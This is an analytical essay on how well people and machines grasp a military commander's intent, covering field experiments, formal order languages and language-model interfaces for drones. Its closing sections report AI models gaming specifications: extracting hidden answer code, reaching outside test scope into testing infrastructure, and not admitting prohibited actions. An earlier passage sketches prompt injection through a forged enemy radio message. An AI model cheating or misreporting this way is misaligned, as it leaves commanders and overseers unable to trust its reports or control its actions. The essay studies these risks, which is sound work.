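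One brigade commander at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground in California, took pride in writing clear intent statements that followed doctrine. One ran to more than 200 words. It began with the purpose, to protect the corps's rear area and the build-up of reinforcements, and finished with an end state. Most of the text in between described method, specifying which hill one battalion should secure, how another should envelop the enemy's advance guard, and where artillery and mines should push that guard. Taken literally, the statement meant that a battalion commander who failed at one of these tasks had also failed the intent.

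At a later briefing in the same exercise, one of his battalion commanders asked what his unit was really supposed to do. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to take care of one particular job, because if he got it wrong the task force making the main attack would not get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably much clearer than the written version. The brigade commander had named one task and explained who depended on it. It probably also helped that the battalion commander had asked a question, and that both men already knew the plan and the ground. The same answer would have meant very little to someone who had not seen the plan.

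### What commanders write

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 intent statements in the early 1990s. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and most had between 76 and 200. Officers were required to write a concise statement, but evidently it could be anything from a sentence to a full page.

Both short and long intent statements can be unhelpful. Armchair General, a military history site, gives an example of a commander who wants to advance rapidly and overwhelm the enemy with violent, synchronised fire. This is short, but subordinates would assume it anyway, so it doesn't help them when something unexpected happens. Captain Joel Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, reports that trainers too often saw company commanders issue such lengthy guidance as intent that it was hard to tell from the concept of operations. The Marine Corps Association's *The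 Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* offers one explanation, which is that the commander has to create the intent himself, while most of what comes before it in an order is factual and arrives from higher headquarters.

Klein and his colleagues also sorted the content of 35 statements from brigade and battalion exercises into seven components. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009) compares the results with two surveys, one of 76 Australian officers and one of 103 British military personnel, nearly all from the army. The American ranks are based on how many statements included each component, and the Australian and British ranks are based on how important respondents thought it was. Stewart splits one of Klein's components in two to make the comparison possible.

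| Component | American statements | Australian officers | British personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose (higher-level goals) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reasons for the plan | 4 | 7 | no equivalent |
| Constraints and considerations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | no equivalent |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | 8 | 8 | no equivalent |

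All but one of the 35 American statements described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the higher-level goals, which doctrine treats as central. Details of the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein suggested that the goals might be missing because nobody in the exercise was playing the division or corps above the brigade. Stewart suggests that American commanders may in practice leave their subordinates so little freedom that the subordinates have little need to know those goals.

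Stewart takes this as tentative support for a difference between armies. In his view, the British and Australians treat intent as a boundary within which any solution will do, while the Americans use it to lead the subordinate towards the commander's own solution. A survey of 30 British and 30 American officers is consistent with this. When asked what mattered most to them as commanders, over 80 per cent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task, while about 40 per cent of the Americans chose intent and 30 per cent the task.

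The evidence for a national difference is weak, though. The American figures come from orders that officers wrote, while the others come from what officers said they valued. The British respondents also ranked the plan slightly above the purpose, which does not fit Stewart's account well. The finding that most of the American statements left out the reason for the operation is more solid, at least for those exercises.

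Anti-goals came last whenever they appeared, and only five of the 35 American statements included any. Commanders may leave them out because they expect trained officers to know what to avoid (implicit intent).

### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck tested whether an intent statement guides subordinates when the plan fails. Four active-duty battalions took part: two of tanks, one of mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write a battalion order with an intent statement. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. The battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders believed they were practising how to prepare orders.

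An investigator read all the orders and wrote two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company from completing its mission, but it could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods say the intent statement contained enough information to guide the response in both cases.

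Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video until they reached a decision. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched, as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of these as matches, or 53 per cent. After studying the recordings, the researchers rejected six of the 17. In three, the company commander had stayed where he was, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but he had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the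 right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

Officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before moving.

Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement at all. Some had other problems too:

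- They made tactical errors. One commander decided to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way.
- They could not tolerate uncertainty, and put off acting until they had more information.
- They received reports about enemy units but did not change their picture of the battle to fit.
- They stuck rigidly to procedure. When something serious happened on a neighbouring part of the battlefield, they kept to their assigned mission even though this endangered the larger aim.
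- They understood doctrinal terms differently from their superior. A "delay", for instance, means slowing the enemy while giving up ground, and an officer who thinks it means holding the ground will fight a different battle.

Only some of these are failures to understand the commander. The officer who ran out of time might have understood his commander perfectly but misjudged how fast tanks can move, in which case better wording would not have helped him.

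The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and time served had no apparent link to success. This is surprising, since armies expect trust and understanding to grow over time. But with only 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### How much weight 32 episodes can bear

The sample is small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around the 34 per cent figure would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that because each company commander supplied two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight. One battalion commander who wrote badly could have lowered the result for a quarter of the sample.

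The standard of success is also open to question. Stewart points out that Shattuck seems to have asked whether the company commander chose the action his superior had in mind, when an intent statement is supposed to allow several. The three officers who were thinking along the right lines may have been doing what mission command requires. If they count as successes and only the three lucky matches are excluded, the figure rises to 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected might also have been acceptable by this broader standard, but nobody asked whether they were. Shattuck and Woods prefer a close match because several units have to act in step, and a sensible decision by one company can still wreck another's plan.

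The experiment had no comparison group without an intent statement, so it cannot show how much the statements helped. The successful officers referred to the intent more often, but that may be because able officers are more likely both to consult the order and to decide well. The study also used the battalion commander's answer as the standard without checking whether that answer would have worked against the enemy.

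Despite these limits, the experiment shows that competent people can read a written intent, brief it back and still misapply it when something changes. The company commanders were professionals from the same army as their superiors. They had a week to study the order, had given a back-brief on it and were not under fire. Even on the most generous count reported, they missed their commander's intent nearly half the time, though the experiment does not establish a reliable rate for armies in general.

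### Later experiments on wording and understanding

In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) compared two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. Some statements gave the specific actions the commander preferred, and others gave the values by which to set priorities. A police commander, for example, could write "block the north exit first" or "protecting bystanders matters more than making an arrest". Participants ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers measured how closely each ranking agreed with the commander's. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced closer agreement.

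This supports the case against method. Ranking is a better measure than a single match because it also shows whether two people agree about their second and third choices. But a commander has to know his own priorities well enough to write them down, including how much of one thing he would give up for another.

Tone may matter as well as content. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams*, gave teams in a computer game one of two intent statements and found that teams worked together significantly better when the statement contained an "authoritative expression" of the goal. Teams can work well together without doing what the commander wanted, so this is weaker evidence about understanding than the ranking experiment.

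In a multinational planning experiment, Andrew Leggatt tested how well more than 100 participants understood their commander's intent by asking them to label statements about it as true or false. Philip Farrell analysed the same event and found that they were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All the teams were about equally good at recognising true statements, but those closest to the commander in the organisation did best overall because they were better at spotting false ones. Participants from countries where English is not the first language were less accurate but just as confident, so they may not have noticed their misunderstandings.

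Two further results are reasons for caution about easy remedies. In an experiment with American and Singaporean teams, Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues expected more sophisticated command software to improve understanding of the intent, but the teams with basic tools did better. In an Australian exercise, Peter Murphy found that three subordinate commanders agreed closely about what their superior would want but were all wrong.

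Training looks more promising. Orvis and colleagues designed a folding pocket card that leads a company commander through "what if" discussions with subordinates. The commander describes a situation, changes one fact, asks what each person would do and why, and then explains his own reasoning. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, two hours of this increased cohesion and agreement about the commander's intent. The result comes from the card's designers, but it fits the experience of the brigade commander, who also became clearer once somebody questioned him.

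### What the human results mean for judging machines

Critics who reject intent-driven weapons because software might misread a commander should consider that captains often do too, so a machine could match them without being perfect. But 34 per cent is too low a standard for an autonomous weapon. Shattuck's company commanders were choosing where to move and when to fight, and their errors happened on paper, whereas a weapon that misreads an intent can kill someone before anybody notices. In a real battle, a captain also has a radio, neighbours who may object to his plan, and a superior who can overrule him. The weapon should be compared with an officer who has these checks, several of which are removed by jamming, one of the main reasons for giving the machine an intent.

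The experiments suggest testing a machine by giving it a real order, letting it plan, and then introducing a surprise that makes the plan unworkable but leaves the purpose achievable. The commander should write down beforehand which responses would be acceptable and which would not, since Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted three answers they had not expected. Testers would also need evidence of why the machine chose its response. Three of the 17 apparent matches between people were luck, and a drone's position alone would not show whether it stayed there because it understood the order to wait or because it failed to detect the enemy. The false-statement results suggest testing separately whether the machine can recognise what the commander would not want.

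A good score in such a test would still depend on the quality of the statements. Of Klein's 35 examples, 27 omitted the higher purpose. If its plan failed, a machine given one of these would have no stated reason for the operation to guide what it did next.

Machines would also be more likely than officers to all fail at once. Suppose four company commanders each have a 34 per cent chance of reading the intent correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that all four get it wrong is about 19 per cent. Four drones running the same software on the same information would probably all make the same choice, so with the same individual success rate, all four would be wrong 66 per cent of the time. They would also all be right 34 per cent of the time, against about 1 per cent for the officers, which is an advantage when units have to act together. But the drones' agreement would not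 be evidence that they had interpreted the intent correctly, just as it was not for Murphy's three commanders.

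## Turning a commander's words into machine instructions

The order to the platoon at the river included the sentence "Keep enemy vehicles from crossing the river near the village until noon, so that the battalion can withdraw along the north road." A lieutenant can act on that sentence as written, but a group of drones can't, because an autopilot takes coordinates and times, and target-recognition software takes a list of object types. A person or a program first has to work out those inputs from the sentence. On an Aegis ship, a board of officers spends months on this kind of work. Engineers have been trying to make it much faster since at least the 1990s.

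### Orders for virtual commanders

The early attempts were for training exercises. Officers wrote ordinary orders, and support staff retyped them as commands for units in a computer simulation. The support staff could equal or outnumber the trainees, according to Kleiner, Carey and Beach (1998) in *Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders*. They worked on a Pentagon research project aimed at eliminating the retyping by sending orders directly to "virtual commanders", programs in charge of simulated companies.

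Software could easily convert some messages, such as requests for artillery fire, from one format to another because they have a fixed field for each fact. But the paragraph of an operations order that holds the commander's intent, priorities and phases was free text, which software could not translate reliably. For a large demonstration in 1997, people who understood both the army and the simulation had to enter the orders by hand.

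Someone suggested that commanders write this paragraph as a series of standard tasks from the Army's training programme, which the software could have handled. The team dropped the idea because it would have violated the Army's principle of issuing mission orders.

Kleiner and colleagues proposed keeping the paragraph and restricting its vocabulary to terms that doctrine defines. Officers used these terms loosely. They might tell a subordinate to "defeat" the enemy in one paragraph of an order and "destroy" him in the next, although these are quite different tasks. They also padded their orders with phrases like "attack aggressively," which adds nothing because every attack should be aggressive.

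In one demonstration, a real intent statement from a corps exercise set in Korea was cut from 417 words to 214. It was then reduced to a table of fewer than 100 words, with columns for who, what, when, where and why.

The 214-word version keeps nearly everything that matters, but the table leaves out important parts. The corps commander wanted to link up with a South Korean army to encircle the enemy to the east, and to let a South Korean corps pass through to the north and restore the pre-war demarcation line. The table gives the "why" of the corps's attack only as "link-up", with a grid reference, and doesn't mention the encirclement. It lists the passage of the other corps as a condition to complete, but not the reason for it. It also omits the commander's warning about chemical weapons and his remark that losing the rocket launchers and attack helicopters was the worst thing the enemy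 could do to him.

If the enemy escaped to the north before the two forces met, an officer who had read the commander's original words would ask whether the link-up still mattered, while a program that had only the table would keep driving towards the grid reference.

Kleiner and colleagues expected commanders to complain about losing room for personality and emphasis. They answered that commanders should convey these face to face, and that the written order is only a reference and a record. That is a fair answer for human subordinates, but the virtual commanders received only the written order.

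### Battle management language

Battle management language, usually shortened to BML, takes the same approach further. It is a family of formal languages for orders and reports, in which every term has one defined meaning, so that a computer can process them without help. American researchers demonstrated a prototype at the end of 2002 and the beginning of 2003, and the developers had real troops, simulated troops and future robotic forces in mind as its users. Its basic scheme uses the same five questions. The sentence about the river might go into the fields like this (the entries are invented and simplified):

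| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | 2nd Platoon |
| What | Block enemy vehicles |
| Where | River line, from grid reference A to grid reference B |
| When | From receipt of the order until 12:00 |
| Why | Enable the battalion to withdraw along the north road |

Whoever fills in the table has to decide several things the sentence left open. "Near the village" must become two points on a map. If they pick points 500 metres either side of the bridge, the ford a kilometre upstream falls outside the order. "Enemy vehicles" needs a definition that either includes or excludes ambulances. "Noon" needs a time zone, which can be unclear in a multinational force.

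Formal languages have the advantage of forcing people to make these decisions early, while somebody can still argue about them. The drawback is that the writer has to make them before knowing what will happen. The lieutenant could leave "near the village" vague until the enemy turned up at the ford, and then interpret it broadly.

The "why" field holds the purpose, but a program can store a purpose without being able to use it. To use this one, it would need data on where the battalion is and whether the withdrawal has finished, and some way to infer that a vehicle crossing at the ford threatens the withdrawal as much as one crossing at the bridge, none of which the field contains.

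The order also said to leave the bridge standing, because the division would need it. The formal entry for this might be "preserve the bridge". A machine could comply with that entry and still blow craters in the road at both ends. The lieutenant wouldn't crater the road, because he knows the division wants to drive across the bridge.

Hieb and Schade (2007) took on the harder job of expressing intent itself in such a language. They noted that there was a well-established way to model situational awareness but not command intent. They also noted that orders and reports have to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing and expressive enough to convey the commander's goals and concept of operations. Their solution was a grammar, a fixed vocabulary with rules for which terms may fill a field and how the fields combine.

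Some of the three parts of an American intent statement are easier to turn into machine instructions than others. Key tasks are the easiest, because each one is already a small order. An end state can be written as a report dated in the future, such as "15:00, battalion north of the wood, bridge intact", which software could later compare with real reports. The purpose is the hardest, because it links one event to another with a "because", and the software has to be able to reason about that link.

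The detail needed in a BML order depends on the recipient. A human staff can take the single word "block" and plan the rest, which is ordinary mission command. A robot without planning software needs the action broken into steps that each vehicle can execute directly, which is detailed command. BML can express both kinds of order, so writing an order in it doesn't by itself give the machine any discretion.

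### Learning the translation from a board game

All of this still requires someone to fill in the fields. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language in a Low-Data Setting*, tried to train a program to do this from examples. They treated a commander's intent as a set of goals (situations the commander wants) and constraints (conditions any plan must meet), and used the board game Risk as a substitute for war.

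The researchers recruited 230 people online, taught them the game and quizzed them on the rules. Each player saw a simplified map of 21 territories on which two opponents had already placed their troops, then placed 14 troops of their own. The player next rated six fixed goals from −100 to 100. A rating of 100 for "maximise battles", for example, meant fighting as often as possible, and −100 meant avoiding battles. The player then chose up to eight constraints from a long list, such as having troops on a certain continent, and described the whole strategy in ordinary prose. This produced 1,053 examples, with descriptions averaging about 99 words.

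The researchers then trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, to recover the ratings and constraints from the prose and the troop positions. They sorted the goal ratings into five bands, so the model only had to pick the right one for each goal. They also added 4,000 artificial training examples generated from templates.

The test used 30 examples that the model had not seen. For comparison, 114 people recruited online tried to interpret three descriptions each, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received a 1,000-word prompt with the same information as the people. The average scores were:

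| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model beat both, and the differences were statistically significant. But it got fewer than half of the goals right, and random guessing among five bands would get 1.2 out of 6 on average. The constraint scores may also all be slightly inflated, because a strategy could have fewer than eight constraints and, according to the paper's description of its method, a matching blank counts as a correct answer.

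Some of the errors come from the scoring method. The player's own ratings counted as the correct answers, and players used the scale differently. If a player rated a goal 65 and an interpreter rated it 55, the two ratings fell in different bands and the interpreter was scored as wrong, even though a commander would hardly care about the difference.

The human score is a weaker benchmark than it sounds. The interpreters were strangers who had just learned the task and were paid $3.60 for a study that took about 21 minutes on average. A company commander who has served with his superior for a year and can ask questions would be harder to beat. The players also wrote their descriptions right after filling in the goals and constraints, which, as Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge, may have led them to use the same vocabulary. The wording of officers in the field would not match so closely.

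In a separate series of tests in the study, the model's accuracy on constraints was 68.2 per cent when it was given the troop positions as well as the prose, and 65.3 per cent with the prose alone. The gain is small, but it shows that a program can use the situation to interpret the words.

The format limits what the model can learn. It might translate the order at the river into a low score for "maximise battles", because the platoon is trying to gain time, plus a constraint to keep troops at the bridge. The translation would omit the battalion's withdrawal unless whoever drew up the six goals had anticipated it. The project never had a program play the game from the extracted goals, so it did not test whether a partly correct translation leads to sensible play.

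The result is out of date as a comparison between types of software, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and a small specialised model may no longer beat a general one. The human result should stay relevant for longer.

### A tool that briefs back

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, worked with real commanders and free text in the context of mission planning. Future software may try out many courses of action in a simulated battle, but it needs a definition of success, which someone currently has to program by hand for every new intent.

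Their tool analysed the language and grammar of a freely written intent to find the relevant information, then drew the commander a picture of what it had found. It also produced a measure of effectiveness, a formula that a computer can use to score each simulated plan. For the platoon at the river, such a formula might subtract points for each enemy vehicle that crosses before noon and for damage to the bridge.

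Schadd and colleagues devised a numerical metric for how well the tool understood an intent and tested the results with platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were "positively surprised" by the level of understanding and appreciated the feedback. This is somewhat encouraging, but their surprise may reflect low expectations of the tool.

The picture is probably the most useful part because it works as a back-brief, like Sherman's letter to Grant. The commander can spot that the tool has interpreted "near the village" as only the bridge. But it has the same weakness as a back-brief between people. Shattuck's company commanders briefed their plans back to their superiors, and many still went wrong when the situation changed.

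### Language models as the interface

With a large language model, developers do not need to collect a thousand examples first. They describe the required format in the prompt, add a map and a list of the available vehicles, and ask the model to convert the order.

Such a system would usually work in stages. The commander types or speaks the sentence about the river. The language model turns it into structured entries, like those in the BML table, or into calls to other programs. Planning software then decides which drone watches which stretch of river, and each drone's autopilot flies its route. If a drone is lost, the planning software divides the river again among the remaining drones, and the language model is needed only if the meaning of the order is in doubt.

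This arrangement still uses a formal language, but the language model, rather than the commander, fills in the fields. People and ordinary software can then inspect the order. A simple program can reject an order with no end time, or one whose coordinates fall outside the permitted area, before any drone takes off.

The Pentagon is paying for something like this. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, opened its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit expected to make several awards totaling up to $100 million. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the software should let one operator direct many unmanned vehicles of different makes in more than one domain of warfare, including vehicles not designed to work together.

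Commanders could give their intent by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Autonomous Warfare Group when the competition opened, said they should be able to specify the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want "through plain language". This would replace menus and programming, and operators would still clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

Donovan's four headings fit most of the order at the river. The effect is that no enemy vehicle crosses, the limit is that the bridge stays up, and the timing is until noon. The battalion's withdrawal is harder to place. A commander could list it as an effect, but none of the headings requires the reason for the mission, and many of the American commanders in Klein's sample omitted the reason even when doctrine called for it.

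The competition runs in rounds, or "sprints", of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails a round is eliminated. The companies test their software in the field alongside operators. Evaluators use live tests to judge whether the software reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different kinds of vehicle. The best entries are meant to go straight to contracts for large-scale fielding.

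By November 2026 the department had not published any results, but said it would after the competition ended. It is not publicly known how often the entries misread an order, or whether the evaluators changed the situation partway through to test if the software still served the commander's purpose. Both matter more than the two criteria that ExecutiveGov describes. An operator's workload might fall because the software interprets orders correctly or because the operator has stopped checking what it does, and an evaluator who measured only workload could not tell which.

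### Freestone's objection

The most developed case against plain-language command is Freestone's (2026) *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an occasional paper for the Australian Army. Freestone attributes the problem more to the language than to any particular model. He or she considers language models reasonably safe for low-stakes work such as summarising, querying and translating, but recommends against using them for tasks that involve a lot of trust or autonomous decision-making.

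Freestone treats communication as an attempt to control another's behaviour without force, and starts with animals. Bees tell their sisters honestly where the pollen is because they share an interest. A threatened cat arches its back to look bigger because its interests conflict with its opponent's. People have used language both to cooperate and to deceive, so it developed with plenty of room for vagueness and deceit. But engineers designed programming languages for complete cooperation, with one meaning for each symbol.

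Freestone then compares languages by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context the receiver needs. Natural language and programming languages can both express complex commands, but a programmer has to make everything explicit, while speakers leave a great deal out. Freestone's example is "She didn't like those and we all know why", which is clear to people who were there but means almost nothing to anyone else.

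Armies try to prevent misunderstandings by using phonetic alphabets, code words with fixed meanings, standard formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats a message over the radio. Freestone sees these as ways of making English more like a programming language. They help, but vague orders have still led to disasters, such as the charge of the Light Brigade, which Freestone cites.

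Another precedent comes from computing. From the 1960s, many programmers expected that people would eventually be able to program in ordinary English. That didn't happen, and people usually blamed ambiguity and missing context.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Conventional programming clearly separates instructions from data, but a language model receives both as text in the same input and may treat a sentence in a document as an order.

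### How well the objection holds up

The comparison with animals adds little. A language that developed partly for deceit can still work well between a commander and a machine with no interests of its own. Its success depends on how well the machine interprets it.

Software has become much better at inferring unstated meaning since the attempts at English programming. Freestone borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which Ralph is an elephant and elephants have tusks. A reader infers that Ralph has his own tusks rather than sharing one set with all other elephants, although this does not strictly follow from the two statements. Current language models routinely make such inferences because they have learned from enormous amounts of text what people usually leave unsaid. They can also generally work out who "she" is from an earlier sentence.

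Research on programming that Freestone quotes gave a specific reason why beginners struggle: the computer could neither infer from context nor enter into a dialogue to clarify what they meant. Language models can now do both, if imperfectly. People regularly describe a program in English and get working code. (They also run the code, find the mistakes and ask again, and a commander may not get a second attempt.)

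The other reply is that people already command each other in English. The charge of the Light Brigade resulted from a misunderstanding between people, as did some of the failures in Shattuck's experiment. If ambiguity alone made English unfit for high-stakes orders, it would be unfit for orders to human officers too.

Freestone anticipates this and says that even a system as reliable as communication between people would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks. That may be right, but the reason must be some difference between the captain and the machine. It can't be the ambiguity of English, which the captain faces too.

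An explicit language also does not remove the danger, because a program can parse a goal perfectly even when the goal is wrong. The rules in the Patriot batteries were about as unambiguous as rules can be, and the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

Translation can be a high-stakes use, although Freestone lists it among the safe ones. Turning a commander's sentence into coordinates and target types is a kind of translation, and the stakes are very high if the machine acts on the result.

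Freestone's strongest point is that neither people nor machines can extract unstated intentions from a command alone. They have to know those intentions already or find them in the surroundings. Holder (2017), a US Army researcher, had reached much the same view several years earlier in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*. The paper reviews research on commander's intent and concludes that an intent statement by itself isn't enough for people and won't be enough for robots on most tasks. A robot that has to find cover needs to understand the terrain, and one that has to act in step with soldiers needs to know which events start the next phase. Holder thought the main question was how much extra information the robot needs, and whether to supply it with the order or beforehand.

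A language model has general knowledge about things like bridges and battalions, but someone has to give it the local facts, such as what the brigade commander told his captains at breakfast or that the family at the mill refused to leave.

Prompt injection also remains a problem, and it is worse in war than in an office because the enemy has a strong motive to try it. Suppose the drones at the river use a language model that also reads intercepted radio messages. The enemy could transmit a message saying that the battalion has already withdrawn and that all units guarding the river should return. Soldiers fall for false messages too, which is why armies authenticate orders. Developers can likewise design the drones to accept orders only from a verified source. But the model still has to read the enemy's message to understand the situation, and its designers can't be certain that it will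 treat the message only as information.

Plain language therefore seems defensible for drafting an order, provided that the machine converts it into explicit entries and the commander checks them before launch. This check is similar to readback, with a map added, and it addresses a good part of Freestone's worry, but only while the commander can be reached. If the enemy finds the ford at nine o'clock and the radio link is down, the software has to interpret the sentence again, and nobody checks the new version before the drones act on it.

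## What is lost when a purpose becomes an objective to optimise

Even if the software correctly works out which river, which vehicles and which noon the commander means, the drones can still do something the commander would have forbidden, because an order never contains everything its author cares about.

Planning software usually has an objective, which is a score to maximise, and some constraints. "Stop the tanks" might become the probability that no tank gets across, and "stay south of the road" would be a constraint. The software rejects any plan that breaks a constraint and picks the one with the highest expected score from the rest.

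The stated objective is the score the formula gives each plan. The commander's real preferences are the scores he would give if he could see how each plan turned out and think about it calmly. The software can calculate only the stated objective. As long as both sets of scores rank the same plan first, nothing goes wrong, and this can continue through months of exercises. Problems start when the choice of plan affects something the commander cares about but left out of the formula.

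### The bridge

Take an invented case. A commander orders a group of drones to stop enemy armour crossing a bridge. The drones can destroy the bridge, which works with probability 0.98, or strike the lead vehicles so that the wrecks block the road, which works with probability 0.80. Success is worth 100 points. If friendly troops turn out to need the bridge, losing it costs 80 points, but the order doesn't mention them. (To keep the sums simple, assume that choosing to destroy the bridge always costs the bridge, and that in the 2 per cent of failures some tanks have crossed first.)

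Under the stated objective, destroying the bridge scores 98 and striking the vehicles scores 80. Destroying the bridge scores higher whatever the friendly troops are doing, because the formula doesn't include them. Under the commander's real preferences, destroying the bridge is worth 98 − 80p, where p is the probability that friendly troops need it, and striking the vehicles is still worth 80. Destroying the bridge is then better only if p is below 0.225.

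| p | Destroy, stated objective | Destroy, real preferences | Strike, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.225 | 98 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 74 | 80 |
| 1 | 98 | 18 | 80 |

At p = 0.3, following the stated objective and destroying the bridge scores an average of 6 points worse than leaving it intact. That average looks tolerable because it combines two very different outcomes. In seven cases out of ten, nobody needs the bridge, and destroying it is better by 18 points. In the other three, destroying it is worse by 62 points and leaves a friendly brigade stuck at the river.

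The commander could add a constraint that the bridge must stay up, but the drones would then give up 18 points every time nobody needed the bridge. He would also have to think of the bridge beforehand, and next time he may forget a dam or a power line.

The drones could also query headquarters about whether friendly troops need the bridge. They would then strike the vehicles, for 80 points, if the troops need it, and destroy the bridge, for 98, if they don't. At p = 0.3, the expected value of querying first is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 98 = 92.6, which is 12.6 more than the best option without a query. Querying is therefore worthwhile if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 12.6 points, for example by lowering the chance of success by less than 12.6 percentage points.

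The benefit of asking is greatest, at about 14 points, when p is 0.225 and the two plans are equally good. It falls to 3.1 points at p = 0.05 and 1.8 at p = 0.9, where the answer would rarely change the decision. For software that follows the stated objective, asking is never worth any delay, because no answer about friendly troops could change its score.

### Specification gaming

Destroying the bridge is an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) takes this definition from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues. The drones did what the order said, and nothing malfunctioned.

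*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded it for points because they expected points and winning to go together. The program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

More careful drafting helps, but only up to a point. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no substitute objective is completely safe from gaming. The proof covers a very wide range of possible behaviour, so a substitute may still be good enough when the machine has only a few plans to choose from. An order that gives the machine more freedom of method also gives it more ways to follow the wording without achieving the purpose.

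### Whether capable models still do it

*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017) said that "intelligent things" would be far more likely than people to stick to formally stated goals. It also said that people tend to be vague about their intent and leave many assumptions unspoken, and that they would find it "difficult and infuriating" to state their goals formally enough. Machines at the time also could not understand unstated preferences.

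Unlike earlier systems, language models infer much that nobody has stated and don't reliably follow the rules they receive.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in that setup.

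The estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

- It was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures.
- It was about 71 hours if METR discarded them.
- It was more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, and says the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but that is hardly a reason to think METR exaggerated the cheating. An army that counted only completed missions would likewise count as successes those where the machine had blown up the bridge.

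The tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are a closer parallel to war, because the models have permission to attack some things and not others. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters while staying within a defined scope. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

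One task was impossible because the testers had misconfigured it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. A soldier who cannot complete a task within the rules is supposed to report that.

AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability, so a more capable model can't be assumed to cheat less. When testers asked about prohibited actions, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A commander therefore can't rely on asking the machine afterwards whether it kept to the order.

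*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested in eight settings whether it helps to say explicitly what is forbidden. In one, a model had to record confirmed sales and could reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. All the frontier models gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. An explicit prohibition brought the rate close to zero in the sales task but made less difference in two programming tasks. The researchers also knew exactly which trick to prohibit, and a commander usually wouldn't. Some of these models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, are now old, so the METR and AISI results are better evidence that the problem persists.

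The same study compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards correct reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. This is awkward for the military proposals, because such training is supposed to improve the planning under changing conditions that they call for.

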